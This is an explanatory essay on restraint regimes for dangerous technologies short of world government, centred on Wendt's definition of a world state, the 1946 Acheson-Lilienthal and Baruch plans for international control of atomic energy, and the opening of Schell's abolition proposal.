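# Restraint regimes for dangerous technologies short of world government

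## What a restraint regime is, and what a world government would be

A restraint regime is an agreed set of rules and institutions that limits what states may do with one dangerous capability, such as nuclear weapons, stocks of smallpox virus or uranium enrichment plants. States remain sovereign in other matters and keep their territory, laws and ordinary armies. Some restraint regimes exist as treaties, and others were only proposed.

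Much of the thinking behind restraint regimes goes back to the years just after 1945, when the atomic bomb persuaded many scientists and political thinkers that a world of fully independent states would end in catastrophe. Most of them favored a world government as the remedy. The idea was respectable at the time. Harry Truman, the American president who oversaw the founding of the United Nations, kept Tennyson's lines about a "Parliament of man" in his wallet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*.

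In international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them, though no higher authority can force them to. A world state would end anarchy because it would be a single government over all countries, with a legitimate monopoly of force and the power to compel any of them.

### Wendt's four marks

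The most careful definition of a world state is in the political scientist Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence in a society, and identifies four features in that definition.

The first is the monopoly of force, which means that the people who control organized violence cannot decide on its use independently and always act as a team. Legitimacy means that those who live under this power regard it as rightful, so a gang or an empire that rules by coercion alone lacks it, however complete its control. Sovereignty is the exclusive right to enforce the law. Finally, a state can act as one agent because its members share enough of a common identity to put the group's judgment above their own.

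Wendt lists three changes that would have to happen before a government of the whole planet could meet this definition. States would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about organized violence from a procedure with authority over them. The third is the main break with the present, because today a state that helps another against an aggressor does so by choice.

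Wendt requires little else. A world state could leave culture, economics and local politics alone, and it would not need its own army if it could command national armies to enforce its decisions. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify. Wendt also thinks such a state is inevitable and guesses that it will arrive within a century. That prediction is far more contentious than his definition, which is useful whether or not one believes the prediction.

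### Why the bomb seemed to require a world state

The argument borrows from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people submit to a ruler because without one even the weak can kill the strong. Hobbes did not extend this to states, which were much harder to destroy than people. Nuclear weapons removed most of that difference. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney compares the older state to a billiard ball, which survives collisions, and the nuclear-age state to an egg. If states are now as fragile as Hobbes's individuals, they seem to have the same reason to accept a common power.

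Albert Einstein argued publicly for world government within weeks of the war's end. "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable," he said, as reported in Time's *Einstein on Politics*. He wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. In remarks carried by the Evening Post's *World Government* (1945), he warned that without an agreement, world government would come anyway, through a war that left one power dominating the rest. In a private letter now at Vassar College (2025), he complained that his fellow physicists opposed secret armament but shied away from the conclusion that only a world government should have military power, a point on which he saw no room for compromise.

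Hans Morgenthau reached the same conclusion more slowly. He was the leading realist of his day, explaining world politics by the struggle of states for power, and he had at first dismissed world government. Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* traces how hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles changed his mind by 1960. The reasoning is roughly that the danger of nuclear war ends for good only if every state disarms. A few hidden missiles would be decisive against rivals that had kept none, so no state will disarm unless it is certain that the others have. Only a body that can inspect everywhere and overpower any state that cheats can provide that certainty, and such a body is a world government. Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government."

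Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but, for the time being, impossible, and he did not campaign for one. He argued that states compete in arms because they compete for power, so they would have to settle the contest for power before they could disarm, and the Cold War was nowhere near settlement. Deudney adds a further condition from Morgenthau's thought, that a world state would need a world identity that does for humanity what nationalism does for nations.

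### The designs of the 1940s

Advocates of world government disagreed about how much power it should have. A committee led by Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, was among those who wanted the most. It worked from late 1945 to mid-1947. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a "Federal Republic of the World" to which national governments would surrender their arms. The people of the world would elect a convention, with one delegate per million inhabitants, and the convention would choose a president and a ninety-nine-member council. The republic could levy taxes, issue money, regulate commerce, supervise migration and rule on border changes. Earth, water, air and energy would be the common property of the human race. A small Chamber of Guardians under the president would control the armed forces. States could keep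 domestic militias, but the Guardians would limit their numbers and technology.

Very little of this concerns nuclear weapons. The Chicago committee saw competition between national states as the root of both war and injustice, and set out to replace it altogether.

Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, proposed a narrower but still drastic plan in which member states would pool all their military forces and keep only local police. The pooled troops would serve mixed together and away from home, as the regiments of the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done, so that local loyalties would not influence them. He hoped to confine the new authority to security, though he suspected it might need some say over economic matters too. No member could secede, which he admitted carried a risk of civil war. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he wanted the others to go ahead without it, keep no military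 secrets, and let Soviet observers into every session.

The minimal world federalists went further. As Deudney describes their scheme, the world state would possess only a monopoly of nuclear weapons, which it would use to keep the peace among states. Einstein sometimes sounded like one of them. In 1948 he wrote that mankind would be safe only if a supranational organization alone had the authority to possess such weapons (quoted in the Gisborne Herald's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report*, 1948). Taken literally, the minimal design is odd, because a government with bombs and no police can threaten to destroy a country that disobeys but has no milder way to make it obey.

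James Burnham, an American political writer, proposed that the United States build an empire by using its early monopoly of the bomb to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then forming a world government. The result would hardly count as a world state at first by Wendt's test, since most of its subjects would have had good reason to think its rule illegitimate. It also resembles the outcome Einstein feared, in which the victor of a world war rules by permanent militarization.

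### Two reasons to want something less

One reason is the fear of a world tyranny. People can flee a national tyranny and other states can oppose it, but under a world tyranny there would be nowhere to flee and no other state to oppose it. This fear predates nuclear weapons. One of Wendt's critics noted in a reply for the World Government Research Network that Immanuel Kant argued against a world state in the late eighteenth century.

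Supporters of world government in the 1940s knew the danger well. They devised many checks and balances, Deudney writes, but none that seemed strong enough to rely on. The Chicago constitution, drafted by Hutchins and colleagues, shows the difficulty. It barred serving officers from the Chamber of Guardians and allowed no three of its seven voting members to come from the same region. Yet the Guardians' technical and strategic decisions would be final, and secret whenever they chose. They could also propose a state of emergency, in which two-thirds of the council and of the highest court could suspend freedom of speech and assembly for renewable periods of six months. These safeguards are serious on paper, but they depend on a council and a court without troops to restrain the chamber that controls all the armed forces.

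Not everyone thinks the fear of tyranny is decisive. Morgenthau called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster" in 1947, but Craig points out that by 1960 Morgenthau no longer saw tyranny as a reason not to build one, and instead saw it as a problem for the builders to solve.

The other reason is that states refuse to merge, and the record on this is fairly clear. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with a plan for international ownership of dangerous atomic work. According to Craig, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would consider giving up its own atomic project without an ironclad guarantee that the other had done so. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a "99% guarantee" too weak. Einstein suspected that Soviet leaders did not believe their social order, and with it their own power, could survive inside any supranational system.

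The reasons for this refusal still apply after the Cold War. Wendt, drawing on the philosopher Gregory Kavka, identifies two problems with applying Hobbes's argument to states. First, states can deter each other. A state that attacks a nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return, so anarchy is dangerous but less desperate for states than for Hobbes's individuals, and states may prefer a standoff to submission. Second, Hobbes's argument works better for obeying an existing government than for creating one. Disarming is safe once a common power is in place to restrain the others, but until then whoever disarms first is vulnerable.

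States used to grow by conquest or by uniting against an outside enemy. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that neither can now produce a world state. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but very hard to conquer one, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy.

The same distrust can defeat more modest schemes. A state that doubts whether a world government could catch every hidden bomb will have more doubts about a body with fewer powers. Those doubts are strongest where a small secret stock would be decisive and easy to hide, and they should weaken if either condition is missing. States will also ask who runs the body. Craig's main objection to Deudney's proposal for a nuclear union without a world state is that it would amount to American dominance, so illiberal nuclear powers would reject it.

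### Where restraint regimes sit

Deudney sorts thinking about nuclear weapons into three schools, which he calls repair, reform and revolution. The repair school treats the bomb as one more in a long series of weapons. It holds that states should build the bomb in quantity, plan for its use and look for the next innovation that will counter it. Its members distrust arms control, which the strategist Colin Gray, who belongs to this school, called "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible." Deudney thinks this school has in many ways most influenced what nuclear states do.

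Reformers rely on deterrence, the expectation that nobody will start a war that is sure to destroy them, but worry that accidents, haste or bad judgment could make it fail. They want agreements that make deterrence more stable and are content to leave both states and anarchy in place. The revolution school holds that such weapons have made the old order unworkable and that the world needs a different one. Some of its members want a world state, while others, including Deudney, want authoritative limits on the weapons without one.

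Restraint regimes fall between ordinary arms control and a world state, though the line between them and arms control is blurred. Deudney describes a continuum from "shallow" to "deep" arms control. The main treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are at the shallow end, because they mostly limited missiles and bombers and left each side in charge of a large arsenal. An agreement becomes a restraint regime, as the term is used here, when it takes a capability, or its most dangerous part, out of the free control of individual states. Reformers with no revolutionary aims negotiated several agreements that do this.

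The line between a restraint regime and a world state is sharper. Suppose all states have agreed to enrich uranium only in a handful of plants monitored by international inspectors. One of these plants is in a large, well-armed country, whose soldiers expel the inspectors and take over the equipment. Whether the arrangement is a restraint regime or a world state depends on who could stop that country.

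In a world state, the government has the right to compel a response to the seizure, which is a crime or a rebellion. It can order a response that every member has a duty to join, even if national armies do the fighting under its command. The response might still fail or turn into a civil war.

Under a restraint regime nobody has that right in practice. Inspectors can raise the alarm, and each of the other governments then decides for itself whether to protest, impose sanctions, rebuild its own weapons or go to war. The regime lets them learn of the seizure early, while there is still some time before the seized plant can produce a bomb.

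The country in the example has to be large, because a coalition can usually coerce a small one even under anarchy. Wendt calls violence by "rogue" great powers the key problem for any arrangement short of a world state, and he expects such arrangements to be unstable until someone can hold great powers to account. Defenders of restraint regimes mostly accept that nobody can, and try to ensure that a great power gains little by breaking the rules.

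### How restraint works without a ruler

Two common methods of restriction are containment and the freeze. Containment allows a dangerous material or activity only in designated places and under agreed rules, like the enrichment plants in the example. (The American policy of limiting Soviet influence, also called containment, is a different thing.) A freeze stops a capability, an arsenal or a political claim from expanding. One agreement can use both methods. A freeze is often the easier of the two to negotiate because nobody has to hand anything over, but it also preserves any lead one party has, which gives the party behind a reason to refuse.

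Neither is worth much without verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement. The usual means are inspections, declarations and satellites. Parties use them to look for breakout, a party's move from compliance to possession of the forbidden capability, whether openly or in secret.

Warning time is the time between the detection of a breakout and the moment the violator has a usable capability. Suppose a country needs twelve weeks to get from a seized plant to a working weapon, and its neighbors need eight weeks to prepare a response. If inspectors report the seizure on the first day, the neighbors have twelve weeks of warning, four more than they need. If the country instead builds a secret plant that satellites find only in the tenth week, the neighbors have two weeks of warning and their response comes too late. A regime can improve its position by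 making breakout slower, making detection faster, or preparing the response in advance. Deudney calls slowing breakout "lengthening the fuse" and regards it as the common project of arms control and disarmament.

### Six questions for every case

Restraint regimes for bombs, germs and computers differ too much for a single measure of success. Six questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What does the regime restrict? It may cover a finished weapon, the material that goes into it, a kind of research or a stretch of territory. Limits on finished weapons alone leave states much closer to breakout than limits on the materials do.
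2. Who holds the restricted thing? An international body may own it, a few states may keep it under inspection, or everyone may have to destroy it.
3. What do states keep? Einstein would have left them local police, and the Chicago committee small militias. A restraint regime leaves armies alone, and where a technology is dual use, with both peaceful and military applications, it has to decide how much of the peaceful side to leave as well.
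4. How do the parties detect cheating, and how much warning time does that give them?
5. What follows a breach? There may be a fixed penalty, a vote in some council, or only what each government decides to do.
6. How may a party leave? Einstein would have forbidden secession and accepted the risk of civil war, while the union that Deudney proposes would have an explicit right of withdrawal. Such a right makes a state readier to join, but it also opens a lawful path to breakout for any member patient enough to give notice.

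## The 1946 plan for an international owner of dangerous nuclear work

In 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb they were building. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. He wanted a complete exchange of information, international scientific cooperation and some "guarantee of common security."

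Bohr later called his goal an "open world." The idea is that states arm in secret largely because they fear what their rivals are doing in secret. If every country could see into the others' laboratories and factories, it would be hard to start a bomb project unnoticed, and countries would have less reason to try. An offer of openness made before the bomb existed would also have been harder to mistake for a threat.

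Bohr proposed no stages, no method of verification and no arrangement for existing plants or uranium supplies. Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took up the idea. Churchill said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but he had struck Roosevelt mainly as a possible security risk.

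International control of atomic energy became official policy within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defense against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), a resolution of 24 January, the UN General Assembly asked the new commission how to keep atomic energy peaceful, eliminate atomic weapons and protect countries that complied from countries that cheated.

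The United States now needed a proposal of its own. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their conclusions on 16 March, after about seven weeks of work. People soon called it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though Oppenheimer drafted most of it.

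### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first considered the remedy most people had in mind, a treaty outlawing atomic bombs, enforced by inspectors. They concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is either uranium enriched in the isotope 235 or plutonium, a metal that reactors make from ordinary uranium. The steps to get this material are mostly the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs. If a treaty bans bombs but leaves the industry in national hands, every country can lawfully complete most of the steps toward a weapon. Inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for, or notice a small diversion from a large legal flow of material.

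That would take a great many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that good people would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads in the 1920s. Inspectors who did nothing but inspect would also fall behind the science, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

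Inspection would also cause political difficulties. Foreign officials with special immunities would question citizens of every rank, and the consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone. Each inquiry would challenge the host country's good faith. Sooner or later someone would bribe or threaten an inspector, or a government would be accused of doing so.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report treats national rivalry as the fatal objection to relying on inspection. As long as countries own the plants, each has reason to build up its capacity and to suspect the others of doing the same. That suspicion gives them a motive to start secret programs, so the inspection system would cause some of the cheating it was meant to detect.

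The consultants still wanted inspection, but much less of it. They proposed giving the dangerous stages of nuclear work to a single international owner and forbidding them to everyone else. Under a ban on bombs alone, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to prove what its owner intended to do with the uranium. If only an international body could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and finding one would be enough to raise the alarm.

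International ownership of dangerous nuclear work was the report's best idea, and it does not depend on the details of 1946. It makes a violation easier to recognize, though not necessarily easier to find. The drawback is a world monopoly in what people then expected to become a major industry.

### Dangerous work and safe work

To keep the monopoly small, the consultants had to say which activities belonged in it. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon, or could do so with small changes. The problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that material into a bomb.

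The first was easier because uranium is the only substance found in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a similar metal, can become bomb material only with uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only under special conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to watch. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

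The proposed division relies partly on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | The international body only | Every weapon starts here |
| Enriching uranium | The international body only | Yields bomb material directly |
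| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The international body only | Yields bomb material directly |
| Research on atomic explosives | The international body only | It must know what to look for |
| Power reactors burning denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under license and supervision | Two or three years from diversion to a few weapons |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under license | Too little material to matter |
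| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No use in weapons |

The safe power reactors run on fuel that only the dangerous plants can make. The dangerous reactors also give off usable heat, and the consultants calculated that they would have to produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor. About half of any large atomic power industry would therefore belong to the international body. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the science changed, and wanted that body to keep redrawing it.

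Although its purpose was to prevent atomic war, the proposed international body would study how to build better atomic bombs. The consultants argued that ignorance was more dangerous than doing this research, because a discovery could suddenly make a safe activity dangerous, and the body had to learn of it first.

### What the Authority would own, run and license

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the chapter on its functions, which begins with ore. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and only its staff would mine and refine the ore. Its geologists would survey continuously and need a right of access to any region, though the consultants hoped early surveys would rule out large areas.

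It would also build and run the plutonium reactors and the enrichment plants, including the existing American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The host country would receive the electricity at the plant's edge and decide how to distribute it. Safe power plants might go to the countries that bid the most, which would favor places without cheap coal or rivers to dam.

Anyone who wanted to build a safe reactor would submit the design to the Authority for approval and lease the fuel from it. The Authority's engineers would visit often to advise the operators and would see the inside of the plant while there. The consultants thought this would work far better than visits made only for inspection. They planned no large-scale inspection except in the search for ore.

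A country might try to build everything in secret. The consultants conceded that camouflage could hide a single illegal site, but they argued that getting from mine to bomb took so many large and peculiar installations that the whole effort "should be impossible to hide." They wrote that every system of safeguards carries some risk, and that the question was whether the risk was bad enough to justify giving up and letting every country arm.

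The plan gave much less detail about who would control the Authority. A United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee an American agency, and the Authority would recruit its staff from many countries. The plan left the rest to a charter that diplomats would negotiate. Control was the most important issue to settle for a government that expected the Americans to dominate any such body.

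### What would happen if a country seized a plant

The Authority would own the most dangerous factories in the world but have almost no means of defending them, because no guard could hold a plant against the host country's army. The consultants accepted this, and wrote in the chapter on organization (also at Atomic Archive) that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token.

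To guard against seizure, the charter would spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries in a way that kept a strategic balance between them. If one country expelled the Authority's staff and took over the plants on its soil, the other host countries could take over similar plants on theirs, so the seizure would bring no lasting advantage.

The seizure of an international factory would also be impossible to overlook. The consultants put great weight on signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid," because they were thinking of public opinion as well as governments. People could argue about a report that some kilograms of plutonium were missing from the accounts, but not about soldiers at the factory's gates.

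Finally, the seizure would not produce bombs at once. The Authority would design its plants to minimize danger, keep stocks small, and hold most of its material in a form unsuitable for weapons. The consultants estimated that under those conditions a country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough weapons to significantly affect the outcome of a war.

Suppose a country seizes its plants on 1 January and needs twelve months to make bombs. If its rivals take over their own plants by the end of the month and work equally fast, they finish one month behind, or six months behind if they spend six months arguing first. They can also use the year to attack the seized plants with conventional forces before any bombs are ready. The warning time helps only governments that act on it, and the plan would neither oblige them to act nor set a penalty for seizure. Other countries would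 respond "alone or in concert," which could mean a renewed arms race from a roughly equal start.

The same mechanism covers a country's withdrawal. The consultants set no terms for withdrawal because they did not draft a charter, but a country that took over the plants on its own territory would in effect have left.

The scheme has weak points even on its own assumptions. It promises security to "the major powers," so a country with no plants would have to rely on a friend that had some. Equal plants in each country also don't ensure a balance between alliances. If five countries have equal plants and four of them are allies, the fifth has little reason to feel secure. The estimate of a year is for making bombs in quantity, and a country might have its first few sooner. That mattered less in 1946 than it did once a single hydrogen bomb could destroy a large city.

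The estimate also assumes that the country has not prepared in secret. If it had already built a hidden workshop for assembling weapons, or a plant for purifying denatured fuel, it would need well under a year.

### Denaturing

To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, the Authority would mix in another isotope of the same element that makes the material a poor explosive but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. Isotopes of an element have different weights but the same chemistry, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them again. To separate them, a country would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

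The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and many readers mistook denaturing for a solution. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gathered a group of its leading scientists to correct that impression. Twelve signed a statement, which the department issued in a press release on 9 April (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Two of the signers, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had helped write the report.

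The scientists estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, the delay would be only "some months." They wrote that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for as much as a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. In some cases, denatured material could still explode, though much less powerfully. They thought denaturing would probably help within the larger plan, but that a system relying on it alone could not provide adequate safety.

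The consultants had already said that denaturants could be removed and had warned that new discoveries might weaken the method. But the statement showed how much the activities they had listed as safe depended on denaturing. Without it, a country with a licensed power reactor would have a store of bomb material.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided and say denaturing is not technically possible. This is fair for plutonium, since almost any mixture of its isotopes can make a weapon of some kind. But it is too harsh for uranium, because most power reactors today run on uranium with only a few percent of isotope 235, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further.

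### The transition

When the consultants wrote, one country had all the bombs and nearly all the plants, but under the full plan no country would own either. The transition was the hardest part to negotiate, and the consultants mostly left it to others. In their section on it, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, they argued that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

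The plan required that control of raw materials come first, because nothing else was safe without it. Beyond that, the United States would hand over its ore, plants, bombs and laboratory to the international Authority on a schedule still to be negotiated. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority started operating. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but the letter did not specify when.

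Knowledge would be shared in a similar order. The Commission would need some secret theory just to discuss the proposals. The committee estimated that sharing it might save a capable rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb program. The design of the bomb could stay secret until the last stage, when the Authority took up explosives research.

The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be in a favorable position. That same advantage could worry a Soviet reader. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreign geologists at the start, but its main benefit, the elimination of the American arsenal, would come near the end. In between, it would have to trust the United States to carry out the plan.

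If the United States had given up its bombs first, it would have carried the risk instead, because it would have had to rely on Soviet promises about territory that nobody had yet inspected. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a basic obstacle to such agreements, since any sequence of stages favors one side.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Two days after the consultants finished, President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch was a wealthy financier in his mid-seventies whom Congress trusted. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and the consultants declined to work under him, partly to keep their freedom to object.

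Baruch gave his speech on 14 June 1946, at the Commission's opening session. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), he kept the proposal for an international authority that would own or control the dangerous activities and license the rest. Once the system was in place, the manufacture of bombs would end, existing bombs would be destroyed, and the authority would have all the information about atomic energy. His main addition was punishment for specific violations, including possession of an atomic weapon. He proposed that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape the penalty. The veto allows any of the Council's five permanent members to block a decision.

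Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch made two further changes. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, which weakened the monopoly where the consultants had most wanted it. He also asked for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, without offering anything comparable from the American side. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

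Much of the debate that followed was about the veto, although several critics thought it irrelevant. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war or not as they chose, whatever the Council's voting rules. They seem to have been right, since a vote to punish the Soviet Union would have had no force behind it except the armies of the countries that voted for it. Baruch's proposal to punish a seizure, rather than make it unprofitable as the consultants had tried to do, required the kind of power that a world state would have and the United Nations did not.

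The clause still had a political effect. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew. In Craig's reading, accepting the plan would have invited Council action that the Soviet Union could not block.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to secure compliance.

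Gromyko's proposal was the kind of treaty the consultants had rejected, and in some ways it was weaker, because it put off the question of inspection. The historian Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, thought the proposal was deliberately vague about control. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet government did not expect the proposal to succeed and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American program. The proposal required the United States to disarm before anyone had agreed on how to check the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch's plan would have ended Soviet secrecy before the United States gave up its bombs.

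### The vote of December 1946

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The Commission's scientific committee reported in October that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The committee had deliberately excluded political questions, and its Soviet member called the information behind the report limited and incomplete.

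On 30 December, the Commission approved a report to the Security Council that followed the American plan on most points, including the ban on vetoing punishments. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the next day's New York Herald Tribune story, which survives in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

Documents of the time show that this vote took place in the Commission. Craig places it in the Security Council, as do Zaidi and Dafoe, who add that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the Commission's chairman sent the report to the Council on 31 December, and it was on the Council's agenda the following February. Because the Commission could only recommend, the ten votes did not put the plan into effect and the abstentions did not block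 it.

In March 1947 the Council failed to agree and sent the matter back to the Commission. The Commission adopted a second report in September, this time with the Soviet Union voting against, and declared an impasse in May 1948. The Soviet Union then vetoed a Council resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November.

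### Why the governments refused

Craig argues that the details of the American offer hardly mattered, because each side demanded certainty that the other had disarmed. He thinks that Stalin would never have accepted even the milder March version, and that Truman and his advisers shelved that version once they had considered the possibility of Soviet cheating.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion, but their explanation is messier. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and they spend much of their study on how the policy was made.

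Secrecy distorted the plan from the start. Groves decided who could know what, and used this to win arguments. From late 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years. But the rules on classified information made Groves's estimate hard to challenge. Military planners also lacked information. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

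Much of the support for international control was shallow. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise because it expected the American lead to last for decades. Both governments kept negotiating largely so that the other would take the blame for failure. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

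Only the scientists could have written so detailed a plan, and their forecasts of the Soviet bomb were better than Groves's. But they had little influence once politicians took over, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. They also spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy in the United States. Oppenheimer had made a poor impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist."

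These findings qualify Craig's argument because they imply that American leaders demanded certainty partly because they had bad information about how long their monopoly would last. How much certainty a government demands depends on what it expects to happen without an agreement. If American leaders believed that their monopoly would last twenty years, a plan that was 99 percent safe could look worse than no agreement, but the same plan might have looked better if they had expected the monopoly to last four.

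Better information would probably not have saved the plan, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, and would have opened up a state that depended on being closed. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb by the autumn of 1945. Unlike Craig, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two powers with equal arsenals might have reached a symmetrical bargain without a world state to enforce it.

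### Whether the design failed

The Authority never owned a mine or ran a reactor, so the events of 1946 cannot show whether balancing its plants among countries would have deterred a seizure. They do show that the consultants were wrong to treat the transition as a separate problem. A restraint regime needs a way to get started that does not leave any major party feeling exposed for years, and the consultants did not have one.

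Under any schedule, the plan also could not have shown how many bombs the United States had already made, because controlling mines and factories only prevents new ones. The Soviet Union would have had to rely on American assurances or production records as evidence that none remained hidden. This uncertainty was small when the arsenal held about seven bombs, but it grew with every year of production.

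Some of the plan's technical assumptions have since proved wrong or outdated. The consultants thought fusion was out of reach on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952. This mistake did less damage to the plan than it might have, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off and so still requires fissile material. Their confidence that a secret program would be too large to hide has held up less well. They noted that enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature." Modern plants use gas centrifuges, which need far less space and electricity.

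*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists work that revives the idea of an international owner for AI. For nuclear technology, governments chose inspection instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to plants that remain under national control, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had considered first and rejected.

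## Jonathan Schell's plan to abolish nuclear weapons but keep the power to rebuild them

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell, a staff writer for The New Yorker, wrote that most of the world had declined to think about them very much. The book described what a nuclear war would do to New York City, the United States and the human species.

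The book had no plan for preventing such a war. In a passage later quoted in The New York Review of Books, Schell wrote that the task was "to reinvent politics: to reinvent the world," and that he was leaving it to others. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* read the book as an argument that world government was imperative.

Schell published a plan two years later, in *The Abolition* (1984). The historian Martin Sherwin, who edited a later edition of both books, said in Library of America's interview *Martin J. Sherwin* that the plan answered complaints that the earlier book lacked a roadmap. Schell now wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, "which the world shows virtually no interest in founding." He still expected politics to change eventually, and according to The New Republic, he saw abolition as a "way station" where people could regroup before taking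 on the problem of sovereignty.

### Ratifying a stalemate

Morgenthau had argued that states must settle their contest for power before they can disarm. Schell answered that nuclear weapons had already settled it, at least between the superpowers. Neither side could take the other's half of Europe without risking its own destruction, so force could no longer decide the quarrel. Schell thought the two governments could agree to leave things as they were and then remove the weapons, without needing a world parliament to settle their dispute.

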